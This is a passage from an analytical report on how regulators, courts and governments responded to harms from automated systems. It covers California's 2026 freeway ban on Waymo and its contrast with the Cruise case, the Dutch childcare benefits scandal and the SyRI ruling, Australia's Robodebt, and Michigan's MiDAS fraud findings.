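| Injury | One woman, seriously hurt | None |
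| Earlier fix for the same fault | No | Yes, after the May incidents |
| DMV's stated concern | Unsafe response to a crash, and misrepresentation | Repeated entry into construction zones |
| Time from incident to order | 22 days | 6 days |
| Reach of the order | All driverless operation in California | Freeways only |

The DMV responded faster to Waymo, whose case involved no injury, but more strongly to Cruise, whose case did. It could act faster on Waymo because it had already spent half a year dealing with the company's trouble in construction zones, whereas in 2023 it first had to find out what had happened with Cruise. The stronger response to Cruise is harder to interpret because the case involved both a serious injury and a company the DMV no longer trusted.

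The public learned of the Waymo order only on 17 November, six days after the DMV issued it. The Interstate 280 video may have added to the pressure on the department, but news coverage of the ban came too late to have caused it.

### The crashes that did not happen

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles with no human driver. The company calculates that they had 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, 95 percent fewer causing serious injury or death, and 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. These figures appear in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

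Each percentage is how much lower Waymo's crash rate per mile is than the human rate. Waymo calculates its own rate from the crash reports it must send to NHTSA. Its researchers calculate the human rate from police crash records and estimates of how far people drive in the same cities, and they adjust it for the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human injury rate because people do not report every minor injury crash to the police. They count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

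Suppose human drivers in these places have 4 injury crashes per million miles. They would then have 1,080 crashes over 270 million miles. An 82 percent reduction would leave Waymo with about 194, or 886 fewer. If the true human rate were only 3 per million, Waymo's 194 crashes would still be a 76 percent reduction. So the benchmark would have to be far too high for the difference to disappear.

The comparison is much weaker for deaths and for freeways. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so about three deaths would be expected in 270 million miles of ordinary human driving, which is too few for a reliable comparison. Freeway driving is probably a small part of the total, since Waymo's passengers first rode on freeways in November 2025 and the company paused the service in May. A good record on city streets is weak evidence of how a car will handle a freeway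 lane closed by cones.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's cars and software change constantly. Many of the 270 million miles therefore come from versions of the system that the company has since altered. An update may make the cars safer or introduce a new fault.

Reimer also thinks matching human drivers is only a starting point, and that a company expanding its service should be "magnitudes safer". That fits with experiments in which people demand more safety from machines than from other people. Waymo's serious-crash rate is one-twentieth of the human rate, a more than tenfold reduction. Its rate for all injury crashes is between a fifth and a sixth of the human rate.

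If Waymo's calculation is roughly right, hundreds of people have avoided being hurt, but nobody can name one of them because the estimate comes from comparing two rates. The woman under the Cruise car was one person whose story outsiders could follow. A prevented injury has no victim to interview and no family to bring a lawsuit, so the main party drawing attention to it is the company that profits from the cars. Regulators have reason to discount that company's claims, even when they are correct.

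### Why a repeated failure counts as evidence

The DMV's case against Waymo can hold even if these figures are correct, because an average over all driving can be excellent while one situation remains dangerous. In a construction zone, the people at risk are workers on foot beside fast traffic. An empty car entering their zone is a failure even if nobody is in its way that night.

The recurrence matters more than the single incident. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman stressed that the November incidents followed restrictions and corrective action after similar ones in May. The November incidents showed the DMV that Waymo had changed the software and put the cars back on the freeway without solving the problem. That is evidence about how well the company tests its repairs, and it gives the DMV less reason to accept the next assurance. Three cars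 making the same mistake in the same place is also worse than three unrelated human errors, because every car running the same software may share the fault.

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but outsiders cannot work out how often its cars fail in work zones without knowing how many they passed through correctly. Human drivers make this mistake too, and roughly 900 people a year die in crashes in American work zones. Some passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway will now ride with a human driver. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways as well, the ban will cause some injuries that nobody will trace to it. The DMV's order was a reasonable response to the evidence it had, but nobody has published the freeway data needed to judge whether the order was proportionate.

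### School buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past buses in Atlanta and Austin. The cars often stopped at first but set off again before the bus turned off its lights or withdrew its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Austin's school district recorded 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the road.

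NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025. Its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists "Media Reports" as the prompt, so publicity clearly started the official process in this case. Waymo said it had finished updating its cars by mid-November, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 of them. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. The Austin school district could only ask for a suspension, because a 2017 state law keeps local bodies from regulating driverless cars.

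The violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one on the morning of 12 January 2026, when an empty Waymo stopped for a bus picking up students in Austin. The car's software prompted a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms. Five cars outside Waymo's fleet also passed the bus, and nobody was hit. Reimer's point that people still do much of the work behind a driverless car applies here, since a software update alone cannot correct a remote assistant's wrong answer.

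In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* dates the query to 6 November, the day after the Route 101 incident.

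In both the school bus and construction-zone failures, Waymo promised a fix, the fault came back, and the company reported no collisions. The school bus failures had the more sympathetic potential victims, and cameras on the buses recorded the violations. Yet NHTSA was only beginning to ask whether the recall had worked almost ten months after the January incident, while the DMV took six days to bar the cars from freeways. The DMV's control of a permit can explain that gap, which salience cannot.

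### Blocked emergency crews and new rules

Robotaxis have also stopped in front of fire engines and ambulances, or stalled where crews needed to work. These obstructions are easy to see, but if someone is injured or dies after help arrives late, it is hard to prove that the delay was the cause. These incidents have nonetheless led to broader rules than the Cruise crash did.

California's DMV adopted its new rules in April 2026. Police can now cite a driverless car for a traffic violation. Emergency officials can electronically order a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the cars must leave or avoid the area within two minutes. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reported that a company that ignores such an order may face permit restrictions or suspension. The rules also set standards for remote staff and require more data, according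 to Sierra Daily News. The industry's trade association welcomed the rules as a workable path to running more cars.

Texas followed in June. Operators there will need a licence and an emergency plan, and the state will oversee their fleets more closely. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) linked the change to cars that had blocked first responders. But the legislature had passed the underlying law in 2025, and California's emergency-zone rule implements a 2024 law. The 2026 incidents therefore did not start the process, though they may have shaped the details and made the rules easier to defend.

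In San Francisco, Waymos stalled and ran out of battery during the Fourth of July celebrations, and some needed towing. Later that month, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews or driving through crime scenes. Mayor Daniel Lurie, who had welcomed Waymo onto the city's car-free Market Street the year before, stood beside him at a fire station for the announcement (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). The proposal isn't binding, but an embarrassing traffic jam was enough to get one of Waymo's political allies to appear with Mullin.

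NHTSA announced its own plans in July. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, called interference with emergency crews unacceptable and said NHTSA would meet developers about it. He also described a longer project to define "behavioral competencies", meaning what a driverless car must be able to do on the road, along with tests to measure them. This would give NHTSA its first national standard for how the cars drive. The agency will begin by asking for public comment and aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

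The same programme also loosens rules. In June NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless cars, which would help Tesla sell a robotaxi without human controls. It also wants to remove or amend other requirements, such as the one for mirrors. Morrison argues that a car no human will ever drive should still have to stop as well as any other, but does not need a brake pedal. The stalled bills of 2017 offered a similar exchange of easier design rules for more safety reporting, but this time the agency can attempt it without Congress.

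## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began scoring childcare benefit applications by risk. It needed nobody's permission, whereas Waymo needed a state permit, which let California bar the company from the state's freeways in November 2026, six days after the Route 101 incident. For years the tax authority wrongly accused parents of fraud and ordered them to repay sums that many could not afford. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The affair brought down the national cabinet in January 2021, a larger political consequence than any robotaxi crash has had, but by then some families had been in trouble for most of a decade.

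### How a small mistake became a large debt

The Netherlands introduced the benefit in 2005 for parents who work or study and use registered childcare. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) puts the state's share of the bill at up to 96 percent for low-income households and 33.3 percent for high-income ones. The tax authority paid the money in advance, calculated the final entitlement afterwards and reclaimed any excess.

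If a parent had not signed the childcare contract, or had paid their own share late or incompletely, the authority could treat the entire benefit as excess, reclaim it, and stop all future payments.

The repayment rule cost poorer families the most, even before any software was involved. Suppose a year of childcare cost €15,000. A low-income family would receive €14,400 and pay €600 itself. If the parents could prove payment of only €500 of the €600, the authority could demand all €14,400 back. A high-income family that received €5,000 would owe only that amount for the same mistake.

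The authority also assumed, without checking, that parents whom officials had labelled as fraudsters had acted with deliberate intent or gross negligence if they had received more than €10,000 in a year or had to repay more than €3,000 in total. This assumption barred them from repaying in instalments, so the low-income family in the example would have had to repay €14,400 at once. According to Amnesty, the authority used the €3,000 threshold simply to get through thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly. Families lost jobs and homes, and some parents became ill or divorced.

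### What the model did

Amnesty reconstructed the risk-classification model from government papers, parliamentary debates and an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority. The model scored new applications and renewals by how likely they were to contain errors. Parts of it were self-learning, meaning it adjusted its risk profiles from experience without a programmer writing each change.

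One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Applicants without it received higher risk scores, although any legal resident who worked or studied could qualify for the benefit. A self-learning model can make such a bias worse. If officials check foreign applicants more often, they find more errors among them, and a model that learns from those checks may raise their scores further.

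As soon as the model selected a family, the authority suspended its payments, and an official then investigated. The official could see that the family's score was high but not why. Parents had to send more evidence, but when they asked what was missing or wrong, the authority often didn't answer. The official could label them fraudsters for even the slightest error. The authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were right.

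Between 2013 and 2020 the tax authority also used a secret blacklist called FSV to record suspicions, some of them unsubstantiated, about at least 244,273 people. An article in the AI Incident Database reports that being on the list raised a parent's risk score, and that people could not find out why they were on it.

### From the first complaints to a fallen cabinet

In 2014 the tax authority stopped the benefits of several hundred parents who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven, because it suspected the agency of fraud. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency, began contesting the decisions. In 2016 and 2017 four official advisory bodies warned that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt.

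Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote an internal memo in March 2017 that called its conduct in the Eindhoven case wrong and advised compensating the parents. Her superiors did not act on it, and the memo became public only in 2020. Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of compensation. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, reported that the authority had treated 232 of the families with disproportionate harshness.

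The newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws brought the story to a wide public in September 2018. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept pressing ministers for documents. Omtzigt belonged to a governing party, so his questions were awkward for his own side. In December 2019, parents who had asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. The pages gave newspapers an image of the affair to print, which a statistic could not have done. The responsible state secretary resigned that month.

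In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"). It concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. Prosecutors had announced a week earlier that they would not open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

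The resignation did little electoral damage to the governing parties. An election was already due in March, and the pandemic dominated the campaign. Rutte's party won 34 of the 150 seats, one more than before, and the four governing parties together rose from 76 to 78. Leijten's Socialist Party fell from 14 to 9. The same four parties formed the next cabinet in January 2022, again under Rutte.

A resignation is also not a binding response. The first binding change came on 23 October 2019, about 13 months after the story broke, when the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, ruled that the authority did not have to reclaim the entire benefit over a partial shortfall. The court was deciding individual appeals, so it is unclear how much the publicity influenced it. By comparison, Arizona suspended Uber in eight days, and the 13 months exclude the years before the Dutch story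 broke.

### How far the algorithm was to blame

The affair has become a standard example of algorithmic harm, but Amnesty describes the model as a "small but important" part of the scandal and does not attribute all the damage to it.

The biased model affected which families were harmed, but the rules for reclaiming money determined how badly. If the tax authority had picked files at random, families would still have lost whole years of benefit over minor errors, though foreign nationals would have been less likely to be among them. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only what parents had been overpaid, the selected families would still have suffered discrimination and suspended payments, but far fewer would have owed tens of thousands of euros.

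Some families did not need a risk score to get into trouble at all. In Eindhoven officials suspected the agency and then went after its customers. The criteria for compensation also have little to do with software. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter that Palmen sent to parliament on 3 July, lists five signs that the authority was biased against a parent:

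- It stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case.
- It asked the parent for too many documents.
- It ran a zero-tolerance investigation.
- It found something missing and did not ask for it.
- It refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

A parent can meet any of these criteria regardless of how their file came to an official's attention, so the number of recognised victims does not measure how many people the model harmed.

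The statute was partly to blame because it had no general hardship clause that would let officials spare a family from an absurd result. But it did not require them to reclaim everything. In 2019, after years of upholding the all-or-nothing practice, the Council of State ruled that the law allowed a proportionate approach, and in 2021 it acknowledged that it had been too strict for too long. Parents who had gone to court earlier had lost, even though they were right about the injustice. In February 2024 a second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"), found that parliament, government and the judiciary had all failed, and that the same thing could happen again.

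The model still treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and the authority stopped people's payments based on a score that neither they nor the official could examine. By the end of 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had ruled on 31 parents' complaints against the benefits office. It found indirect racial discrimination in 27 cases, direct discrimination in one and none in three, according to Ministerie van Financiën. These rulings concern how the office treated parents, so they do not establish how much of the discrimination was due to the model.

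The term "algorithmic harm" thus fairly describes how the authority selected many families, but it does little to explain why they were ruined. This makes the cabinet's fall limited evidence about the salience asymmetry. The harm was non-physical and diffuse, and it eventually produced an enormous political response, but most of the anger was at the state for treating its citizens as criminals and ignoring their complaints.

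### The SyRI ruling

The clearest Dutch decision against an algorithmic system concerned System Risk Indication (SyRI), not the system used in the childcare benefits scandal. SyRI allowed public bodies to combine records on subjects such as work, tax, benefits, housing and debt, then generate reports on people who might be committing fraud. The government had used it in poorer neighbourhoods. A group of civil-rights organisations, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued.

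On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion into people's lives. The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so the people affected could not defend themselves and the court could not check how the system worked. The court also saw a danger that the system would discriminate against people in poor areas.

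The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. The ruling did not help the benefit parents, whose cases involved a different model and a different law, but it does count against the salience asymmetry. The claimants had a treaty right and organisations with the money and patience to sue. They did not have to prove that SyRI had ruined anyone, and they had no injured person or sudden event to show the court.

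### What changed

The reforms came one at a time over several years:

- In 2020 parliament added a hardship clause to the benefits law, so that officials could depart from the rules when the outcome would be grossly unfair. Together with the 2019 ruling, this did more than any measure on algorithms to prevent the same debts from recurring.
- In November 2021 the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million. The decision, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), states that the benefits office had no lawful basis for keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities from at least January 2016 to June 2020. The IT news site Computable reported that the office should have erased them in January 2014.
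- In 2022 the same authority imposed a further €3.7 million in fines over the FSV blacklist. A government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, lists the separate amounts, including €750,000 for inaccurate data and €500,000 for poor security.
- In November 2022 a law on the compensation programme took effect. It set out what victims, their children and their former partners could claim.
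- In December 2022 the government opened a public register in which public bodies describe the algorithms they use.
- In January 2023 the data protection authority set up a department to coordinate the supervision of algorithms. It tracks risks and works with other regulators, but public bodies do not need its approval before they start using a model.

The fines, which total €6.45 million, look small relative to the harm. They are about three times what Cruise paid over its reporting of a single crash. They also only moved money within the state, because Dutch privacy fines go to the treasury, and the embarrassment may have mattered more than the amount.

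### The compensation programme in 2026

Within weeks of the December 2020 report, the government promised every recognised victim at least €30,000, without first requiring parents to prove all their losses. But the number of applicants more than doubled between April 2021 and the end of 2023, and officials had to sort through all of their files. The table shows the position on 31 December 2025, using figures from the Ministerie van Financiën.

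| | Number or amount |
|---|---|
| Parents who applied | 69,577 |
| Parents recognised as victims | 43,753 |
| Average award to a recognised parent | About €40,400 |
| Children who had received their own payment, of up to €10,000 | 115,368 |
| Formal objections filed | 19,903 |
| Objections resolved | 11,200 |
| Budget for the whole programme, 2020 to 2028 | €11.3 billion |

By then, parents had received just over €1.7 billion in standard compensation, and about 60 percent of them had received the €30,000 minimum, according to the government's answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. The rest of the budget includes debts, payments to children, help from municipalities and nearly 1,900 staff. About €4.3 billion of it is for 2026 to 2028.

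The number of victims is disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper *NRC*, citing seven people close to the assessments, reported that the government had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) relays the newspaper's finding that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, which delayed help for real victims. Palmen called the account incorrect and incomplete. She argues that the surviving records show only that the authority sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent replied. She has refused to reassess the cases, so nobody will be able to settle the number. If *NRC* is right, some people received money they were not owed while real victims waited for help.

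The largest unfinished task is compensating parents whose losses exceeded their standard award. They had filed more than 20,000 claims by June 2026, and the government expects about 26,000 and wants to compensate everyone by the end of 2027. Most parents choose to go through a foundation that hears each family's story and then assesses its losses. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported in September that the foundation was handling about 300 claims a month and needed to reach at least 675. At 300 a month, it would finish about 4,500 claims by the deadline, compared with about 10,000 at the higher rate.

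A Dutch agency that misses a deadline can owe the applicant a penalty for each day it is late, but in June 2026 the Council of State concluded that these penalties no longer gave the government an effective incentive to decide on time. In October, the cabinet sent parliament a bill to clarify the steps and deadlines for municipal support for parents (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*).

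The children's claims are at an earlier stage. By late 2022 Statistics Netherlands had counted more than 2,000 children taken into care since 2015 whose parents were recognised victims. It also found that similar families outside the scandal had children taken into care about as often. The debts may therefore not have caused most of the placements, but this average doesn't show whether they did in a particular family. The government had promised to review all the files. In September 2026 EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that the government would not do so for now. EenVandaag also interviewed a couple whose two daughters had only recently come home from foster care.

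On 25 November 2026 the District Court of The Hague ruled in an interim judgment that the state had acted unlawfully towards the children of one victim. The court held that the state could have foreseen that years of reclaiming the benefit would harm them (Van Arendonk, 2026, *Rechter oordeelt*). By 3 December, members of three parties had put questions about the ruling to the government (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*). If other courts follow the ruling, many of the children who have received a fixed payment may have grounds to claim more.

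The tax authority's selection methods are also still under scrutiny. Ministerie van Financiën's *Beleidsreactie op brief “Verzoek tot het maken van een plan”* (2025) records that the data protection authority placed the tax authority under special supervision in 2024. The regulator then urgently asked for a plan to check whether the selection tools comply with privacy law, including its limits on automated decisions. The tax authority delivered the plan in December 2025, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026), more than seven years after the scandal broke.

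Parents still receive childcare benefit in advance and may have to repay some of it. Rutte's last cabinet planned to pay childcare providers directly from 2025, then postponed the change to 2027, and its successor aimed for 2029. *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a Ministerie van Financiën letter of 6 July, puts 2026 spending on childcare and other benefits at about €22 billion, for more than six million households.

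## Automated debt and fraud claims in Australia and Michigan

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, billed many people who had made no mistake, whereas the Dutch tax authority turned small mistakes into large debts. Michigan's unemployment agency went further between 2013 and 2015, when it used software to decide, with no human involved, that people had committed fraud. The Australian and Michigan governments both treated a mismatch between two sets of records as proof and left the accused to disprove the claim.

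### How averaging creates a debt

Australians on income support report their earnings each fortnight, and the law bases their benefit on what they actually earned in that fortnight. Employers report earnings to the tax office as a total for a longer period, often the whole financial year. Robodebt's software compared the two records. If they differed and the recipient did not explain why, the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period.

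For example, a person might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose the job and claim benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year, truthfully reporting no income. If the employer has reported A$13,000 for the whole year, the software spreads it over 26 fortnights and gets A$500 in each. The person then appears to have hidden A$500 of income in every fortnight on benefit.

If recipients could earn A$150 a fortnight before their benefit fell, and then lost 50 cents for each further dollar, the software would calculate an overpayment of A$175 a fortnight, or A$2,275 over 13 fortnights. A 10 percent penalty, which the government called a recovery fee, would bring the bill to A$2,502.50, even though the person owes nothing.

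Averaging is accurate only for people who earn the same amount throughout the period. An expert who advised the later public inquiry explained in Austaxpolicy that such steady earnings are unlikely for anyone without standard full-time hours. They are especially unlikely for students, because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

That inquiry was a royal commission, the most powerful kind in Australia. In its overview, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commission explained how Robodebt differed from earlier checks. Officials had compared tax and benefit records for years, but had used a mismatch only as a reason to look at a file. They reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt covered 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, and its designers wanted as little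 human involvement as possible. From September 2016 the government sent 20,000 letters a week.

Robodebt reversed the usual burden of proof, under which whoever claims a debt must show that it exists. Recipients had to document their earnings from as long as five years before, although the government's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The letters left out the compliance team's phone number so that people would respond online. Many former recipients had moved or no longer checked their accounts, and in the 2015 trials only about 40 percent made contact.

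People who replied could also end up with a debt. Some logged on and confirmed the employer's annual figure because it was correct, and nobody warned them that the software would then average it. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

### The warnings before and after the launch

Two departments shared responsibility for Robodebt. Human Services paid benefits and designed the scheme, while Social Services set benefit policy. In November 2014, according to LSJ, a legal magazine, Social Services received advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation". In early 2015, its officials told Human Services that the law would have to change.

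In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then social services minister, signed a brief that mentioned this need. The proposal that went to cabinet soon afterwards omitted averaging and stated that no new law was needed. The government announced the measure in its May budget as part of a package it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

The public learned of the errors within months of the full launch. In December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers and social media carried many accounts of people whose debts were demonstrably wrong, some of whom had first heard of the debts from debt collectors. Journalists also reported a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the human services minister in December explaining that averaging was producing false debts.

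By early 2017, the government therefore knew about the error, its cause and a reported death. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. Ministers instead attacked their critics in the media and insisted that the method for calculating debts had not changed.

Several bodies could have stopped the scheme but did not:

- The Commonwealth Ombudsman looked into it in 2017. Social Services gave him new internal advice that allowed averaging as a last resort but cited no law to support it. He decided not to question the scheme's legality in his report, and ministers then used the report to defend it.
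- Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. Human Services corrected those individual cases, did not seek an appeal that might have settled the point, and carried on averaging. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not easily use them.
- In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, sent Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible. The department never had the draft finalised or acted on it.

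### Two court cases

In 2019 two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, sued the government in the Federal Court. Human Services recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end her case before a judge could rule on averaging. It also asked the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, for an opinion. He advised in September that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt. According to Lawyers Weekly, Human Services waited six weeks to share this advice with Social Services.

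The government settled Amato's case in November, and the court declared that averaged income was not enough to establish her debt. The same month, the responsible minister announced that the government would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone.

The court's declaration came almost three years after the first wave of publicity. The equivalent Dutch ruling took about 13 months, and Arizona suspended Uber's testing in eight days. The salience asymmetry does not easily explain the Australian delay, because Robodebt was visible during those years. News reports named its victims, and at least one reported death was a physical harm. The tribunal members had also identified what was wrong.

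But Arizona was stopping someone else's programme, while Australian ministers would have had to stop their own, give up savings already in the budget and admit that they had taken money unlawfully. The people affected also had little political influence. The Royal Commission blamed politicians of both main parties for years of hostile talk about welfare recipients, and noted that welfare fraud was tiny.

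### Refunds, corruption findings and unfinished law reform

In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and write off A$1.751 billion in debts. Estimates of how many people the scheme affected are higher because not everyone had paid. *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a royal commission, counted about 433,000 people with illegitimate debts, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised in June 2020, according to a summary by the financial regulator APRA (2024).

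The New Daily (2023) put the November 2020 class action settlement at A$1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and A$112 million was new compensation. After the Royal Commission uncovered more evidence, the victims' lawyers reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. A year later, AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the government would legislate to exempt compensation for about 125,000 people from tax and from benefit income tests.

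Labor promised a royal commission before it won the May 2022 election. The inquiry was created on 18 August, according to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into Robodebt*. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, heard 115 witnesses. In her July 2023 report, she called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and in a sealed chapter she referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission.

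The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate the six people referred to it over Robodebt, but changed course after its inspector criticised how its head had handled a conflict of interest. In March 2026 it found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials during preparation of the 2015 cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation in 2017 (Chaney, *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026).

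The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison, and referred nobody for prosecution. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026) quoted the reaction of Felicity de Somerville. The government had taken A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017.

Law reform has moved more slowly than compensation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Agencies would have to explain in plain language how they use automation, offer a clear way to challenge decisions, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended that the government consider a body to audit automated decisions and that it restore a six-year limit on recovering benefit debts.

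As Holmes had recommended, parliament in 2024 revived the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that monitors how agencies make decisions. It has not yet passed the general law on automation. In July 2026 iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the Attorney-General would lead work on one. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions, and would generally stop them from automating decisions that call for discretion. The bill was still before parliament that month.

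### Fraud findings without a human in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Managers wanted software to decide as many parts of a claim as possible. Court records, including the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's 2023 decision in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, describe the process for handling fraud.

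1. MiDAS compared claimants' records with information from employers and other agencies. It also searched old claims, going back as far as six years.
2. If it found a mismatch, it sent a questionnaire to the person's online account. The form asked whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. One of the listed answers was "I needed the money".
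3. If the person did not reply within ten days, or chose certain answers, the software found them guilty of fraud.
4. The agency then sent notices giving the person 30 days to protest. After that the finding became final, and the agency could seize tax refunds and part of the person's wages.

The questionnaire did not explain what the person had supposedly done wrong. Many people who had stopped claiming benefits years before never saw it, because they had no reason to check their accounts.

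MiDAS also averaged income, but over a quarter instead of a year. Someone who earned US$5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost their job would appear to have earned US$400 in every week. If they truthfully reported no income for the nine weeks they received benefits, the software could treat each report as a lie.

Michigan could demand repayment of the benefit plus a penalty of four times the amount, compared with a 10 percent penalty in Australia. A person accused of wrongly receiving US$2,000 would owe US$10,000 before interest. The fund that collected the agency's penalties and interest grew from US$3 million to more than US$69 million in about a year. As in the Netherlands and Australia, the government had a financial reason not to examine its claims closely.

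In one Michigan case, the Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he had intentionally misled it and owed US$19,910. He protested in time, but the agency still seized his tax refund the following June. He sued on 9 September 2015. Three weeks later the agency declared its decisions "null and void" and then returned his money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

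### How often MiDAS was wrong

In August 2015, the agency stopped using software alone to decide fraud cases. In April 2016, Michigan's Auditor General found that the agency also needed to explain its accusations better. FOX 17 (2016), a local television station that had been covering wrongly accused people for about a year, reported on the audit.

Later that year, a state review found no fraud in 93 percent of the cases it checked, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). This figure covers only the roughly 22,000 computer-decided cases that officials had reviewed by then, though people often apply it to every MiDAS case. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final count.

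| How the agency decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85 percent |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44 percent |

Together these percentages amount to about 44,000 reversals, or 70 percent of the cases. They exclude nearly 5,000 cases that had already gone through appeals.

Cases that went to an investigator were reversed about half as often as the others, though they may have differed to begin with. Staff involvement still did not prevent thousands of false findings, partly because staff used the same averaged wages. By May 2017 the agency had reversed 6,872 of the cases in which staff had some involvement. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72 percent of those reversals to averaging wages across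 a quarter.

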